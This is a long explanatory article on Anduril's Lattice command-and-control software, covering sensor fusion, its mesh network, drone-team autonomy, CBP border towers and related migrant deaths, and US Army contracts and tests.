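# Anduril's Lattice: command-and-control software for drones, weapons and border towers

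## What is Lattice, and how does it turn sensor data into action?

Lattice is software that the American defence company Anduril Industries sells to armed forces and border agencies. It takes in readings from radars, cameras and other sensors, combines them into one map of what is where, and sends instructions to drones, towers, weapons and other machines. Militaries call this work command and control (C2), the means by which commanders see a situation, decide, and direct forces. Much of Lattice runs on the machines themselves, so a camera tower can spot a vehicle, or a drone can follow one, without waiting for a computer at headquarters.

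Palmer Luckey and Trae Stephens founded Anduril in 2017 with Matt Grimm, Joe Chen and Brian Schimpf. Luckey had created the Oculus Rift virtual reality headset and sold his company, Oculus, to Facebook. Stephens was an investor who had worked at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. Schimpf left Palantir to become Anduril's chief executive, and the founders recruited others from Palantir and Oculus. Defence firms usually wait for a government contract before developing a product. Anduril's founders wanted to build finished products first and sell them off the shelf, according to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*.

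That plan works better if the products share their most expensive part. Ferguson, in *Anduril*, quotes Luckey as saying that more people work on Lattice than on all the company's hardware combined, and that each dollar he puts into it pays off about 30 times over across the product range. The first product to use Lattice was the Sentry Tower, a relocatable tower with camera and radar for the US border. In *How AI Is Changing Warfare*, an interview on the site of a16z, an Anduril investor, Schimpf recalls that computer vision was only just starting to work in 2017 and that his engineers had to make do with desktop graphics processors.

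### From a radar return to a track

Suppose an unknown drone is approaching a base. A radar picks up a faint return about a kilometre out, and a few seconds later the camera on a nearby Sentry Tower detects something small in the same part of the sky.

The first step happens on the tower. According to *Principles*, a page of Anduril's public developer documentation, the early Sentry Towers did their own computer vision and sensor fusion (combining readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is where), sorting suspected threats from the background without an operator. This saves bandwidth because the tower can send a short message with a position and a probable type instead of video.

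Anduril does not publish how accurately its towers and drones recognise objects, including how often they raise false alarms or miss something. It also does not publish the design of its vision models or what it trained them on. Lattice has map icons for labels such as "fighter", "Cessna 172", "bird", "person" and "possible person", so a connected device can mark an identification as uncertain, but the labels don't show how often a camera mistakes a coyote for a possible person.

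Once a detection looks real, the software opens a track, which is a running record of one detected object's position, motion and probable type. Tracking software generally doesn't confirm a track right away. In MathWorks' *Track-Oriented Multi-Hypothesis Tracker*, the manual page for a commercial engineering tool, a new track starts as tentative and changes status only after enough further detections. Anduril has not published its rule for confirming a track.

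Lattice records everything on its map as an "entity", which Anduril's *Entities overview* likens to a bag of components that developers can mix and match. Each entity needs an identifier, a flag that marks it as live, and the name of the integration (the connected program or device) that created it. It also needs an expiry time less than 30 days ahead, unless it is something lasting, such as an airfield boundary. The other components determine what kind of thing it is. An asset is something that an operator or a connected system controls, like the tower. A track is something that friendly forces do not control, such as the drone, a truck, a person or an animal. A geo-entity is a shape on the map, such as a zone in which autonomous vehicles may operate.

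An object drops off the map if no sensor refreshes it before its expiry time. A sample track in the documentation expires five minutes after its creation.

The base now has one report from the radar and one from the camera, and the software has to decide whether they describe one drone or two. Engineers call this step association, or correlation. Thomas and Turpen (2013), in *Considerations for multiple hypothesis correlation on tactical platforms*, treat it as a step that must come before fusing tracks. Suppose the radar puts the drone at 1,000 m with an error of 30 m (one standard deviation), and the camera puts it at 1,020 m with an error of 10 m. If the errors are independent, two readings of the same object would typically differ by about √(30² + 10²), or 32 m. These readings differ by only 20 m, so the software can treat them as one object. If the camera had reported 1,200 m, the gap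 would be more than six standard deviations, and a second drone would be the better explanation.

To merge the two readings, the textbook rule weights each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its error:

- radar weight = (1/30²) ÷ (1/30² + 1/10²) = 0.1
- camera weight = (1/10²) ÷ (1/30² + 1/10²) = 0.9
- fused distance = 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1,020 = 1,018 m
- fused error = √(1 ÷ (1/30² + 1/10²)) ≈ 9.5 m

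The camera gets nine times the radar's weight because its error is a third of the size. The fused error is slightly below the camera's 10 m, so even a poor second sensor helps a little. That gain depends on the errors being independent. If both sensors sit on one tower whose recorded position is wrong by 15 m, both readings are off by that same 15 m, and the formula understates the error. A wrong association is worse, because if the camera was watching a bird, the formula gives a precise position for an object that does not exist.

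This calculation only illustrates the principle, as Anduril has not published its algorithm. Its documentation describes a "Lattice fusion engine" that correlates tracks from different sources, and shows what data such an engine can use. The entity fields listed in Anduril's *Get entity* include the uncertainty of a position and a record of whether Lattice has matched the entity with another one or separated the two again. Elsewhere, Anduril defines the uncertainty as an ellipse around the estimated position, with the lengths of its axes in metres and the probability that the object lies inside. An ellipse is suitable because a sensor's error can be larger along one axis than the other. A radar typically measures distance better than direction, while a camera typically measures direction better than distance, so the camera in the example is unusually good.

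### From a track to a proposed response

The drone now appears as a single symbol on the shared map, which the military calls a common operational picture. Its record names the source of the data and carries a "disposition", such as friendly, neutral, suspicious or hostile. *Publish entities to Lattice*, an older page of Anduril's documentation, explains that the asset usually makes this assessment, and that the label may change from suspicious to hostile as more information arrives. So connected equipment tends to make the first judgement that a track is a threat. A separate field records the source of any override.

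The logic behind such a label can be simple. Anduril's *Auto Reconnaissance*, a sample program for developers, monitors incoming entities and checks whether any track that is not friendly has come within a set distance of an asset. If one has, the program marks the track as suspicious and creates a task for the asset to investigate it. This rule uses no machine learning. The sample is a teaching aid and is not evidence of how Anduril's fielded software works, but it shows that a step in Lattice does not have to use artificial intelligence.

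Tasks are the second part of the data model, after entities. In Anduril's *Tasks overview*, a "taskable agent" can be a machine, a piece of software, a group or a person. Each agent's entity record lists the kinds of task it can perform, such as visual identification. Each new task includes the name of the operator or program that created it, and Lattice gives it the status "sent". The agent reports its progress and any errors, then marks the task as done, successfully or unsuccessfully, after which nobody can change it. For the drone at the base, the first task might send a surveillance drone for a closer look. The next would go to an effector, which is anything that acts on a target, such as an interceptor drone, a jammer, a gun or a missile. Who must approve that second task depends on military rules and how the customer sets up the system, not on the task format.

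*We saw a demo of the new AI system powering Anduril’s vision* (2024) describes a demonstration that an MIT Technology Review reporter watched at Anduril's California test site in November 2024. When a Sentry Tower flagged an approaching truck, Lattice prompted the operator, who sent a Ghost surveillance drone with one click. The drone flew itself to the truck. The tower's camera lost the truck behind some hills, but the truck's position stayed on the screen because the Ghost had already found it. Someone then got out of the truck and launched a drone. Lattice labelled that drone a threat and offered to send an attack drone, which flew out and locked on. One more click would have ordered the attack drone to hit the other drone, but Anduril isn't allowed to bring down drones at that site.

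The handover behind the hills is the most informative part because two different sensors maintained a single track. The rest deserves some caution because Anduril staged the exercise on its own range with its own equipment, against one truck and one drone. Such a demonstration cannot show how often the labels are wrong.

### Lattice Mesh, when the links are poor

This works only if the radar, the tower and the drones can reach one another. In a traditional military network, each device reports to a centre, which sends the combined picture back out, and a device that loses its link to the centre is cut off from the others. Lattice Mesh, the network layer of Lattice, connects devices along many paths, so data doesn't have to pass through a single central server. Each device publishes its data and subscribes to the data it needs. In a company release carried by ASDNews, *CDAO Awards Anduril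 Production Agreement to Deliver Edge Data Mesh* (2024), Anduril describes four functions of the mesh, which are essentially translating data between formats, giving access to it, storing it and moving it.

Allen Ringel, Anduril's vice president of software platforms, told Ferguson that on a weak link the mesh sends the most important data first, and that every node catches up at some point with what the others have learned, though perhaps not in real time. (It follows that two operators can be looking at different pictures for a while.) He would not explain how it works. A fair part of the answer has been public since 2020, however, in a patent. Newman, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Lattice Mesh*, set out a design with these main parts:

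- Messages carry readable tags alongside their encrypted contents. A drone with orders to follow one of a tower's tracks can subscribe to the messages about that track and ignore the rest.
- Each connection carries several streams with different priorities, so live data need not queue behind bulk files.
- Some nodes keep a "backfill" store of passing messages and deliver them later if the first transmission fails. Thomas Keane, an Anduril executive, compared this in the MIT Technology Review article to a text message that arrives when you turn your phone back on.
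- Devices that subscribe to a topic share a key, which the publisher replaces every few tens of minutes. Nodes along the route can pass a message on without being able to read it, and a device that loses its permission soon loses its access too.
- The list of permitted devices spreads by "gossip". Each node asks its neighbours whether they hold a newer signed version and copies it if they do.

The design in the patent is also only partly decentralised. A new device has to register with a hub, which in some versions runs on a central cloud server, and devices must periodically renew their access tokens with that hub. Data can flow without the hub, but how long a cut-off unit could carry on would depend on how long its tokens last. Newman and colleagues also accept that a node can refuse to forward other nodes' traffic and can see where that traffic is going, which matters if an enemy captures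 one. A patent describes possible designs, and Anduril may well have changed its own since.

Anduril (2026) reports that during an Army exercise with more than 65 nodes, the Army cut off satellite and commercial communications and severed a unit's link to higher headquarters. The unit kept sharing data locally and completed an electronic warfare targeting and firing sequence. This is the seller's account, without figures for delays or lost messages. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which pays for the mesh, has a more limited view of it than the advertising suggests. Margaret Palmieri, then the office's principal deputy, said in Breaking Defense's *Decentralizing battle data* that the mesh "is not the answer for everything". Her office had found it very good at quickly exchanging small amounts of data between frontline units. Headquarters staff need other tools because they work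 with huge amounts of information over hours or days.

### How other companies connect their equipment

A mesh is much more useful when machines from different companies can join it. Keane told Breaking Defense that Lattice had translators for more than a hundred types of sensor by December 2024. That month Anduril released a software development kit, which contains code and documentation that other firms can use to write their own translators. The first ten partners included Oracle, Textron and the drone-boat maker Saronic.

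Anduril's *Building with Lattice* describes three things outsiders can build: apps for human users, integrations that connect hardware or data feeds, and data services that work on data already inside Lattice, for example by correlating tracks. To connect a new radar, its maker would publish the radar as an asset and each thing it detects as a track, and would refresh those tracks before they expire. A drone maker would also list the tasks its drones accept and write code that listens for them. Files such as images go into Lattice as "objects", the third part of the data model. Hardware on low-bandwidth radio links can use a compact binary format which, by Anduril's figures, uses 30 to 50 per cent less bandwidth than ordinary web text.

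There is some evidence that outside teams can connect sensors to Lattice reasonably quickly. C-UAS Hub's *Anduril showcases C2 capabilities at Desert Guardian exercise* reports that more than ten sensor teams connected their equipment for Desert Guardian 1.0, a US Central Command exercise, using the public documentation and no direct help from Anduril. The claim comes from Anduril, but it is specific, and the teams involved could dispute it if it were false.

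Calling this arrangement "open" is still generous. Keane said the kit lets third parties publish to the mesh without relying on Anduril, but according to Anduril's page on tasks, developers should agree their list of task definitions with an Anduril representative. Under the April 2025 licence, Anduril alone decides what counts as compatible with Lattice, developers may not use the kit to write software for rival platforms, and the company may withdraw the kit at any time. Breaking Defense compares the business model to Apple's with the iPhone, which seems apt because anybody may build for a platform that one company owns. The Pentagon says it wants to escape dependence on single suppliers, and although this arrangement is better for that purpose than a closed system, much of the dependence remains.

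### Lattice for Mission Autonomy

In the base example, an operator clicks once for each step and each click moves one machine, which becomes unworkable with dozens of machines. In May 2023 Anduril announced Lattice for Mission Autonomy, an extension that lets one operator direct a team of uncrewed vehicles by stating an aim. In EX2's *Anduril launches extended Lattice OS*, Anduril executive Shane Arnott compared this to asking for a touchdown in American football without choosing the plays. In the version for combat aircraft, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril Lifts Veil on Its Combat Drone Software*, a human "quarterback" states the aim and the software turns it into separate tasks for several aircraft. The quarterback can be a pilot speaking aloud in a fighter cockpit.

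In a simplified example, an operator asks four drones to search 12 square kilometres for the truck that launched the intruder, and the software assigns three square kilometres to each. One drone crashes, so the other three take four square kilometres each. Then one of those flies out of radio range, and the software pulls another off the search to relay its signals. The two drones still searching now have six square kilometres each, so the search will take twice as long as planned. The even split is invented, but Arnott told EX2 that the software can reassign vehicles mid-mission and send one to act as a relay. He added that the vehicles check in with their human manager, especially when something unforeseen happens, and that a command post that has to move can hand control of a team to another post.

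A buyer could not test some of the claims in the launch material. Defence Leaders' *Anduril Launches Software to Manage Teams of Autonomous Systems*, which stays close to the company's own text, credits the software with understanding "mission intent" and calls it a reliable teammate. It also lists functions that a buyer could test: piloting the vehicles, identifying threats, limiting the radio and other emissions that give a vehicle away, coordinating manoeuvres, and timing the team's effects on a target. By November 2024 the company had a more concrete list of missions for teams that mix its own vehicles with other firms'. The missions in ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024) include area search, tracking and interception, signal relay, simultaneous arrival and strike.

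Schimpf made the boldest claim at the launch, saying that there were "no technology limitations" and that one operator could control hundreds of systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril’s new tech could allow single operator to control ‘hundreds’* (2023). C4ISRNET's *Anduril unveils software to manage hordes of drones* (2023) reports that Anduril had worked on the product for at least four years and that its executives would not disclose which government bodies they were working with. Reporters at the briefing briefly saw the software in use. The demonstration in California eighteen months later had one operator, a tower and two drones. Sending the same order to hundreds of machines is not especially hard, but it is difficult for one person to respond when thirty of them report something unexpected in the same minute. Anduril has not published its planning method, the rate at which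 its plans fail, or the largest team that a single operator has run in a test.

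## What do the border towers do, and do they work?

The Sentry Tower has run Lattice for longer than any other Anduril product, so the US-Mexico border should be the best place to learn how the software performs in daily use. But US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which operates the towers, publishes very little about what the towers detect or miss. Most of the evidence comes from auditors, journalists and campaigners.

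### From a movement to an alert

The Marshall Project (2026) describes an autonomous tower near Redford, Texas, as a shiny pole on a hilltop, perhaps 30 feet high, with long-range video and thermal and infrared sensors. A Sentry Tower's radar scans the ground for movement, and the tower points its camera at any it detects. Software classifies the image and combines it with the radar reading into a track. If the object seems to be a person or a vehicle, the tower alerts the Border Patrol, the part of CBP that polices the land between official crossings. Agents then decide whether to investigate, according to The Big Bend Sentinel's *Border Patrol installs new surveillance towers in Big Bend region* (2021). The tower cannot stop anybody, so an alert is useful only if an agent is free and close enough to respond.

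CBP also runs towers from other makers, and news reports often mix them up. Three types matter here:

- The Autonomous Surveillance Tower is Anduril's Sentry Tower.
- The Integrated Fixed Tower comes from Elbit Systems. The Star's *Surveillance tech makes US-Mexico border even deadlier* (2022) describes one in Arizona that is more than 150 feet high and can see up to 7.5 miles.
- The Remote Video Surveillance System, from General Dynamics, has cameras that agents steer and watch from a control room.

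CBP is now adding autonomous functions to the two older types, so a tower that a news report calls "AI-powered" is not necessarily Anduril's.

How useful the alerts are depends a lot on how much else is moving. In a hypothetical example, a tower's radar picks up 1,000 moving objects in a day, of which ten are groups of people and the rest are cattle, deer, birds and blowing scrub. If the software recognises nine of the ten groups and mistakes 2 per cent of the other objects for people, agents receive nine correct alerts and about 20 false ones. More than two-thirds of the alerts are wrong, even though the software has labelled about 98 per cent of the objects correctly.

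A stricter setting would reduce the false alerts, but the software would then miss more people. An agent can dismiss a false alert by glancing at a picture, but CBP may never find out about a missed group because the software produces no alert for it.

### Growth, and a law that favoured autonomy

CBP began testing Anduril's towers in 2018. In 2020, with 60 towers, they became a programme of record, which gave them a regular place in the agency's budget. Anduril had deployed its 300th by late 2024, and in December 2025 CBP ordered extended-range towers for about $363 million.

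Congress also helped by limiting the new border tower money in the 2025 budget law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, to towers that CBP has tested and accepted as "autonomous". Roughly, these are towers that can find, classify and track things in real time without constant human control. CBP has said that four vendors passed its test. Earlier press reports had said that only Anduril's towers qualified, which would have given the company a near-monopoly. The law calls for accurate detection but sets no minimum accuracy, so CBP decides what counts as a pass.

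Britain also uses Anduril towers, on the Channel coast, to look for small boats carrying migrants. The sequence of radar, camera and alert is the same, but at sea waves, rather than cattle, produce false radar returns. The towers' record in the desert is therefore a poor guide to their performance on the coast. This also matters for the United States, where CBP intends to put most of its new towers in coastal and maritime areas.

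### What the auditors found

The most authoritative public account of the American programme is two pages in the *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department. The assessment covers all makers' towers together.

GAO gives the number of border towers as 803 in two places and 830 in another. *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders* (Gullo, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, uses 830. The lower figure is probably right, because CBP plans to add 1,497 towers to reach 2,300 by March 2034, which implies a starting count of 803.

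Nobody can say whether the towers are over budget or late, because by September 2025 DHS had still not approved a baseline for the programme, which it created in March 2022 by merging four tower programmes. A baseline sets the agreed goals for cost, schedule and performance against which auditors measure a programme. CBP officials blamed fluctuating funding and "directed procurement" of autonomous towers, the type Anduril makes. They also suggested dropping the affordability analysis to make approval easier, which seems unwise when the programme's target has just risen from a notional 350 towers to 2,300.

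A rough calculation suggests that the funding for the towers should be checked. In August 2024 DHS approved up to 42 more autonomous towers for $34 million, or about $810,000 each. At that price, 1,497 towers would cost about $1.2 billion. CBP expects about $1 billion from the 2025 law, and that money also has to pay for upgrades to existing towers. Long-range models may well cost more than the ones approved in 2024, and other appropriations may cover the difference. Officials told GAO that current plans fully fund the deployments through fiscal year 2028, but that maintaining the towers requires more operating money than CBP has planned.

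In testing, the existing towers met all three of the programme's main performance requirements, which cover detection, availability (how much of the time a tower works) and data transmission. This is the best official evidence that the towers do their basic job, but GAO doesn't give the pass marks or the scores, and testing for future deployments had not begun. None of the requirements covers whether an agent reaches the person a tower detects.

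CBP officials also told GAO that some of Anduril's towers were using Lattice to combine data from separate systems. They hoped to use it as a stopgap while DHS decided the future of CBP's own common map of the border. That would extend Lattice's role beyond Anduril's own towers and make the company harder to replace. Supervision from outside CBP has meanwhile weakened. In October 2025, DHS dissolved the office that oversaw its largest purchases, though it had restored at least part of the office by May 2026.

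Reports of broken towers mostly concern other makers' equipment. *One-Third of Expensive Border Surveillance Towers Don't Work* (Tuccille, 2024) discusses an internal memo, leaked to NBC News, about the Remote Video Surveillance System, not Anduril's towers. Reason quotes the Border Patrol union's complaint that inoperable towers caused "serious Officer Safety and Border Security concerns". CBP says spare parts and new equipment have made both older types more reliable since February 2025. GAO gives no comparable account of how often Anduril's towers break down.

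EFF is sceptical of the idea of a "virtual wall", and the record of SBInet, an earlier tower network in Arizona, gives some support for that view. EFF quotes a 2010 review by the DHS chief information officer, who found that SBInet's prototype "did not perform as planned" and could not grow to the size required. SBInet predates Anduril, and image recognition has improved enormously since then, but better recognition doesn't solve the problem of getting agents to the right place in time.

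### Deaths within range

*The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an MIT Technology Review investigation, opens with the case of José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico on 8 April 2024, aged 31. He was within range of three Anduril towers, but landfill workers saw him first, according to *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), a summary by the news service Newsroom America. He was later found dead 360 feet from the nearest tower, and an autopsy attributed his death to exposure.

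To find out how common such cases were, MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego spent 15 months matching records of human remains with the positions of towers. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) sets out the method:

- The reporters collected nearly 4,000 cases since 2015 with a specific enough location. Volunteer groups had compiled most of the records outside Texas. In Texas, which has no shared online database, the reporters asked 17 county sheriffs for records and got usable ones from 14.
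- EFF's map supplied about 600 towers. The reporters checked their positions on satellite images and spent months working out when each tower had appeared, so as not to count deaths that came before it.
- An Arizona medical examiner helped them to estimate dates of death from descriptions of the remains.
- They modelled the terrain to see whether hills blocked a tower's view of the place where somebody died.

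They found that more than 1,050 people had died within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026, about a quarter of all the cases. Most were not in blind spots. More than 110 died within range of Anduril towers built since 2021, and the rest, roughly nine in ten, died near towers made by Elbit or General Dynamics. These counts don't show whether Anduril's towers work better, because they have stood for fewer years and a comparison would also need the number of people who passed each type.

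The same gap limits what we can conclude from the total. In a passage quoted by Matias (2026), the reporters write that the deaths "are not failures of a few towers", since they occurred within range of nearly two-thirds of the towers in the analysis. But CBP puts towers where people cross, so over a decade, deaths near most of them would be expected even if the towers detected the great majority of the people who passed.

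The total is also too low in some respects, because the map lacks about 200 of CBP's roughly 800 towers and the count can't include people whose bodies have never been found.

The individual cases are stronger evidence than the total. A man 360 feet from a tower should have been close enough to see. Either the tower failed to recognise him, which would be the software's fault, or it recognised him and nobody came in time. Current and former Border Patrol agents and officials described both problems to the reporters. They said that algorithms had mistaken groups of people for cattle and towers had missed crossings, but also that there were too few agents to answer alerts.

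A California case shows why it matters which company made a tower. Graciela Gómez Hernández, 30, crossed near San Diego on 14 September 2025 and sent her family a last message that afternoon saying she couldn't go on. According to *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), a General Dynamics tower stood a mile from her remains, and an Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away, on the other side of a hill. A count of cases "within range" might include the Anduril tower, although it probably could not see her. Times of San Diego found at least 138 such cases along the California border in four years, and MIT Technology Review estimated that a camera would have had a clear view in more than half of them.

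Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower doesn't mean the tower missed a detection. Both points are fair but hard to test, because Border Patrol does not disclose which alerts came in around the time of a death and keeps footage only when an internal investigation begins. CBP spokesman Hilton Beckham said the agency evaluates the towers on detection, coordination of responses, agents' safety and mission outcomes. Neither CBP nor Anduril substantively answered the reporters' detailed questions.

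CBP could settle much of this by checking, for each death near a tower, whether the tower had raised an alert and what agents then did. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that, according to the reporters' sources, CBP had never carried out such an audit, although it has been able to since at least 2015. Auditing just the 110 or so of the 1,050 deaths that occurred near Anduril's towers would show whether the weak point was usually the software or the response.

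### Do towers push people onto deadlier routes?

Critics also argue that surveillance leads to deaths even when it works, because people take longer and harder routes to avoid it. In Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*, border officials in Arizona respond by blaming smugglers for the deaths and saying that they need the technology to find and rescue people.

In the main statistical study, from 2019, Samuel Chambers, Geoffrey Boyce and colleagues at the University of Arizona modelled how much energy a person would use in crossing different parts of the southern Arizona desert, then compared the results with the positions of surveillance equipment and human remains. They found a significant correlation between surveillance sites, migrants' routes and the places where people died. This supports the critics but does not prove that the towers moved the routes,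 since the government also puts equipment where it expects people to walk. The study also predates Anduril's large network.

MIT Technology Review's findings only partly fit this theory. About a quarter of the deaths were within the cameras' range, and most of those were in view. One would expect more of the deaths to be out of range or behind hills if people were successfully avoiding the cameras. Still, a tower can change where people walk without detecting them reliably, as long as they or their guides believe it can see them. A test would compare how routes and deaths changed after each new tower went up with how they changed in similar areas without one. The installation dates that the reporters worked out from satellite images would be a good start.

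### Homes in view

The towers also film people who are not crossing the border. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that the AI-powered towers could see the homes of over a million people on both sides of the border, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s surveillance towers can see into neighborhoods* (2026). The cameras can watch people leaving home and children on playgrounds, and the newspaper found that they could see through a bedroom window. The figure counts the people whose homes the cameras could see, not the people agents actually watch. The whole million should not be attributed to Anduril, because other makers' towers now have similar functions.

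EFF's map shows that many towers stand in or near cities as well as in empty desert. It listed 479 towers on the southern border in July 2024, according to The Markup's *The unsettling nearly normalized surveillance tech monitoring the U.S.–Mexico border* (2024), and about 600 by April 2026, although some of the increase comes from better mapping. The Markup also found that people in border communities had become almost numb to the equipment. That numbness, which is not the same as consent, may help explain why the towers have met less local resistance than one might expect.

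Border authorities say they aim the system only at people entering the country illegally, as The Intercept (2023) reports, but critics are worried about what else comes into the cameras' view. In April 2026, Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP seeks to install surveillance tower in populous CA city* (2026) recorded that CBP had asked San Clemente, a Californian city well north of the border, for permission to put an Anduril tower on a ridge 1.5 miles inland. CBP said the tower would watch for activity offshore, but it would also overlook most of the city. Even if CBP has no interest in the houses, an enforceable limit on where the camera may point, or on what it may store, would reassure residents more than a statement of purpose.

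Learning what a tower has recorded is even harder. *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands* (Rosenthal, 2026) follows the artist D.A. Gonzales, who photographs the cameras and then files freedom of information requests, hoping to find out what they recorded of him. The resulting work, "Self-Portrait", is largely about the limits of what the government will disclose.

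## What has the US military bought, and how has it performed?

The US military has bought Lattice to share data between frontline units and to direct fire at drones, and the Army is starting to run whole divisions on it. Headlines about these deals usually give the contract ceiling, the most the government may spend, which is often far more than it has committed.

| Job | Customer and date | Contract ceiling | Committed sum |
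|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing data between frontline units | Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, December 2024 | $100 million over three years | Not reported |
| Counter-drone fire control for Army units on the move | Army, November 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Counter-drone command for the whole military | Joint Interagency Task Force 401, March 2026 | Falls under the $20 billion contract below | $87.7 million order |
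| Regional air and missile defence in the Western Pacific | Army, prototype contract | Not reported | Not reported |
| Command of the 4th Infantry Division, prototype | Army, July 2025 | $99.6 million | Not reported |
| Shared data layer, starting with I Corps | Army, 30 September 2026 | $1.8 billion over five years | $162.8 million base period |
| Any of Anduril's commercial products | Army, on behalf of the whole government, March 2026 | $20 billion over ten years | Nothing until somebody places an order |

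### What the contracts cover

U.S. Army (2026) describes the contract's $20 billion as a maximum value, "not an obligated amount", and the second five years are optional. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told Breaking Defense that "There's no money attached to it" (*Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order*, 2026). The contract merges more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements and covers hardware and support as well as Lattice. Adding up the ceilings in the table would count some orders twice, because those placed under this contract count towards its $20 billion.

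The first such order came from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which develops counter-drone defences for the whole Pentagon. Defense Daily's *Anduril Says New $20 Billion Army Enterprise Deal Is An ‘Ordering Guide’* puts its value at $87.7 million. Four months earlier, the Army had chosen Lattice for fire control, which matches a weapon to a target and guides the engagement, in its Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver programme. Anduril announced the choice but did not disclose the price or duration, according to Munoz in *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme*.

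The planned Western Pacific "battle manager" would do a similar job over a much larger area. NextGen Defense describes a prototype that combines data from existing sensors and weapons, points sensors at whatever needs a closer look, and helps choose a response to incoming drones or missiles. Commanders could also rehearse scenarios in simulation. Neither Anduril nor the Army has reported testing it.

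Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the largest of these programmes. The Army wants to replace its separate command systems with a stack of four layers: radios and satellite links, computers, a shared data layer, and applications such as maps and fire-planning tools. Lattice is mainly in the data layer. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), only $140 million of the $3.3 billion that the Army requested for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, about 4 per cent, was for data. Nearly 90 per cent was for links and computers.

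The Army hired Anduril's team in July 2025 to build an NGC2 prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, and soon hired Lockheed Martin to build a second one for the 25th. In June 2026 it picked Anduril to lead the common data layer for both divisions. The September award extends that layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions across the Pacific. III Armored Corps in Texas had also begun to receive the basic layers of NGC2, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026). The base period for I Corps is worth 9 per cent of the contract's ceiling, and the rest depends on options that the Army can decline.

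Nobody has published a full price for NGC2. Army officials told GAO that equipping the 4th Infantry Division costs over $1 billion, and the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. At that rate the divisions alone would cost more than $11 billion, although armoured divisions cost more than airborne ones. GAO found that the Army had neither a life-cycle cost estimate nor a schedule showing which units would receive the system after 2027. The Pentagon agreed to produce both. In December 2025 The Washington Times (2025) wrote that Congress's draft defence bill would withhold half of NGC2's development money until the Army secretary reported on the programme.

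### Shooting down drones at Yuma

The best-known test of Lattice as a fire-control system took place over seven days at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, shortly before the Army selected Lattice in November 2025. According to *Anduril's Lattice chosen as US Army's counter‑UAS fire control platform* (Singsit, 2025), Anduril's team took only hours to connect a sensor and an effector it had not known about in advance, and then made four live-fire intercepts, all successful. The quick connection mattered to the Army at least as much as the intercepts, and its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said the service "can't wait a year" for each new sensor or weapon.

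Four intercepts are too few to establish a success rate. A system that stops half of its targets would stop all four about 6 per cent of the time, and one that stops 80 per cent would do so about 41 per cent of the time. The published account leaves out how fast the drones flew, whether several came at once, whether anybody jammed the links, and how often Lattice raised a false alarm. The intercepts are good evidence that Lattice can complete an engagement, but weak evidence of how it would cope with a large attack.

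US Northern Command used Lattice differently at Falcon Peak 26.2, an exercise held at Yuma in September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, reported from the site that at least 20 vendors had to feed their sensor and targeting data into the test range's own copy of Lattice. Robert Fletcher, who leads the range's sensor team, said there were 15 to 30 opportunities to intercept drones but gave no success rate. Because Lattice was the standard for judging the other products, the exercise could show which of them work with Lattice, but not whether Lattice is better than a rival command system.

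### From Ivy Sting to the Mojave

The 4th Infantry Division tested its NGC2 prototype in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting, mostly at Fort Carson, Colorado. Soldiers used the equipment in the exercises, and Anduril's engineers revised the software between them. Zach Kramer, who runs Anduril's mission command work, told Defense One that the company was not waiting to build "some sort of perfect system" (*Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, Washington Technology, 2025).

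In the first Ivy Sting exercise, in September 2025, each trial linked a single sensor to a decision or a weapon. Around that time, crews fired 26 live howitzer missions with the new software beside crews using the old system. Anduril described one team as "struggling with delays" while the other fired "in seconds", but these phrases are not measurements.

The Washington Times (2025) sent a reporter to Ivy Sting 3 and reported more mixed results. The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives. One piece of software was not ready, though it had not been due until January. The division's commander, Patrick Ellis, called the testing "massively successful" but not perfect.

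By Ivy Sting 5, the work involved other services. In Anduril's account, a special operations unit found a target and sent the data to Army systems, where Lattice generated several possible responses. A commander chose one, and the target data went to a Marine Corps rocket launcher without anyone retyping it. Anduril says this cut the process from hours to minutes. That seems plausible, since copying coordinates between incompatible systems is slow and error-prone, but the company did not publish timings or the number of attempts.

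The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is not a vendor, reported on an Ivy Sting event in January and February 2026, probably the fourth. According to GAO's summary, the evaluators found that the event validated key capabilities in all four layers. They judged the radios and other links resilient and effective, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity". The prototype had not yet faced the conditions for which the Army most needs it. Later tests were to examine how the data layer and the cloud interact when communications are poor, and to look for vulnerabilities in the system.

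Ivy Mass, in May 2026, was much larger. Ceder (2026), in *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*, lists more than 160 field computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications, all operating under simulated cyber and electronic attack. McMiler (2026), in *Army Taps Anduril for Up to $1.8B NGC2 Data Layer Rollout*, reports Anduril's claim that NGC2 cut the time for artillery fires by 90 per cent compared with older systems. The percentage is hard to interpret without the starting time, and it does not measure accuracy.

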